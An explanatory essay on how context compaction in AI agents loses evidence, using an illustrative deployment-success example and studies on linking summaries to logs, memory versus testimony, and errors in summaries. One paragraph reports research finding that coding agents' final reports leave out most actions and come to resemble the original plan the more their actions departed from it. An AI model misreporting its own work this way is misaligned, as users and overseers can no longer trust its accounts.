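Suppose an agent has deployed new software 40 times. All 35 routine deployments succeeded. The other five were database migrations, which move stored data into a new structure, and two of them succeeded. The agent summarizes this history as "I deploy reliably, about 93%", which is true, since 37 of 40 is 92.5 percent. The agent then does ten more migrations, and eight succeed.

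| | Routine deployments | Migrations | All deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 40 | 35 of 35 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Next 10 | None | 8 of 10 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| All 50 | 35 of 35 (100%) | 10 of 15 (67%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |

The summary predicts the next deployment well only as long as about one in eight deployments is a migration. If half were migrations, the rates from the first 40 deployments would predict an overall success rate of 70 percent. For a deployment known to be a migration, they would predict a 40 percent chance of success.

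With the log, the agent can raise its estimated success rate for migrations from 40 to 67 percent. With only the summary, it has no earlier estimate to update. It can calculate a rate of 80 percent from the ten new migrations, but this leaves out the three earlier failures. If it remembers that "93%" meant 37 of 40, it can also calculate a new overall rate of 90 percent. The overall rate fell even though the agent got better at migrations, because all the new tasks were migrations, which are harder.

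If the summary had also included the fact that five of the 40 deployments were migrations, the agent could have worked out that at least two of those five succeeded, since only three deployments failed in all. It would then know that between 10 and 13 of its 15 migrations overall had succeeded.

The sentence in the summary has lost several things that the log contained:

- **Exceptions.** All three failures were migrations. A person who judges their own trait may also recall the occasions that contradict it, as the scope hypothesis predicts, but this agent has no exceptions left to recall.
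- **Dates.** If the agent changed its method before the last ten migrations, 80 percent may be a better forecast than 67. The summary doesn't show when anything happened.
- **Sources.** The successes might come from automated tests, from a user's thanks, or from the agent's own assumption that no complaint meant success.
- **Confidence.** By a standard statistical method, the Wilson interval, 2 successes in 5 are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 12 to 77 percent. For 10 in 15, the range is 42 to 85 percent. "About 93%" gives no idea of how many cases there were.
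- **Grounds for revision.** Suppose an engineer discovers that the tests reported false successes throughout March. With the log, the agent can discount the March deployments, but with the summary it can't tell how many there were.

Much also survives compaction. The overall rate is a reasonable forecast for ordinary work, and the agent is as skilled as before because its weights haven't changed. It still has any instructions that the scaffold sends every time, and it can inspect the software it deployed. It can also gather new evidence, for example by trying a migration on a copy of the database. The numbers in this example are made up, but the losses are realistic, because dates, rules and signs of doubt often disappeared in the experiments on agent summaries.

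### What links to the log would restore

A summary could link the claim "I deploy reliably" to the 40 log entries behind it. If the log survives, the agent could follow the link to recover the exceptions and dates, see what counted as a success, and correct the claim if some of the evidence turns out to be bad. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) describes agents that revise their notes but leave the recorded history unchanged. One agent could correct an earlier interpretation because the original images still contained details missing from its written description.

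In *From Lossy to Verified*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the LoCoMo dialogues to measure the effect of linking summaries to the raw log. Their system, TierMem, links each summary to the log pages that support it. A small model, called a router, decides whether the summaries are enough to answer a question or the system should open the log.

| What the system could use | Correct answers |
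|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% |
| Summaries, with a search of the log when needed | 83.6% |
| Summaries, with links to the log when needed | 85.1% |
| The log for every question | 87.3% |

Most of the improvement came from having the log, and the links added 1.5 points. On questions for which the system opened the log, the links raised accuracy from 77.5 to 81.7 percent. The router opened the log for only 71.7 percent of the questions that needed it. These questions were about conversations, not an agent's own abilities. It may be harder to recognize that the log is needed when a claim like "about 93%" looks like a complete answer.

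Links and counts can also disappear when an agent merges its notes. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* reports that an early version of its merging step kept only the fields on a fixed list, which silently removed the number of times the agent had arrived at each lesson. Another error counted some evidence twice. The developers now compare the total support before and after every merge.

An agent can reinterpret old episodes without opening a log if its summary still mentions them. In one of Zeng and colleagues' simulations, an agent used up its allowed actions looking for an apple and a potato and found neither. After finding the same kinds of object in later tasks, it attributed the early failures to the number of actions that searching takes. If the summary had kept only "I am bad at finding food", it would not have contained any specific failures to reinterpret.

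### Remembering or testimony

When an agent reads "I deploy reliably" after compaction, the sentence could count as a general memory of its deployments or as testimony, a report from an earlier stage of the agent that saw them. The choice affects how much the agent should trust the sentence. On Goldman's view, memory preserves whatever justification a belief had, so an agent that remembers needs no new reason to keep believing. An agent that relies on testimony should consider how the writer knew, what the writer may have left out, and whether it can check the claim.

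An agent that reads a summary of its earlier work is arguably remembering that work, because the writer and the reader usually run on the same model and work on the same task. The writer also had the full history in its context, so it was better placed than almost any other witness to report what happened. People can rightly call something a memory even if they have forgotten where they learned it, and their memories may be partly reconstructions too.

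But the reader gets only the words the writer chose, and some of them may be the writer's own inferences. According to *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), an agent can't tell after compaction which entries came from its surroundings and which the summarizing model inferred, and it treats both as facts. The researchers traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused each failure, and in 29 the agent was carrying out a specific entry in its summary. Their remedy, which suits testimony better than memory, is to have a second model check each new entry against the history and remove those without support before the agent reads them.

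There is also reason to doubt an agent's account of its own actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports to their users with the logs of 5,115 real sessions. On average, a report mentioned about one in eleven of the agent's actions. Leaving out routine steps is harmless, but the more an agent's actions departed from its original plan, the more its report resembled that plan. Compaction summaries have a different purpose, so they may not share this fault. If they do, an agent could come to believe that it had done things it only planned to do.

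An agent that distrusts its summary so much that it rechecks everything gains little from having one. Errors in the summary can lead to both unnecessary work and too little checking. In the failed runs that *CompAct-Bench* analyzed, repeating finished work was 18.2 percentage points more common when the summary had omitted something critical. When the summary had distorted a goal or constraint, the agent was 10.5 points more likely to commit to something without checking. These are only associations, but they suggest that a false entry can be more dangerous than a missing one, because it gives the agent no reason to look further.

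*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) recommends that agents treat a first-hand observation differently from a claim reported by an untrusted agent. A summary falls somewhere between the two, because its writer observed the events but its reader did not. When only the summary remains, it is better described as testimony, since the agent knows about the deployments only through what the writer chose to report. If the agent can also retrieve the original entries, it has something closer to a documentary record and can check the writer's claim against it. An agent about to migrate a database should therefore treat "about 93%" as a well-placed witness's report on a different mix of jobs, and open the log or practice on a copy first.
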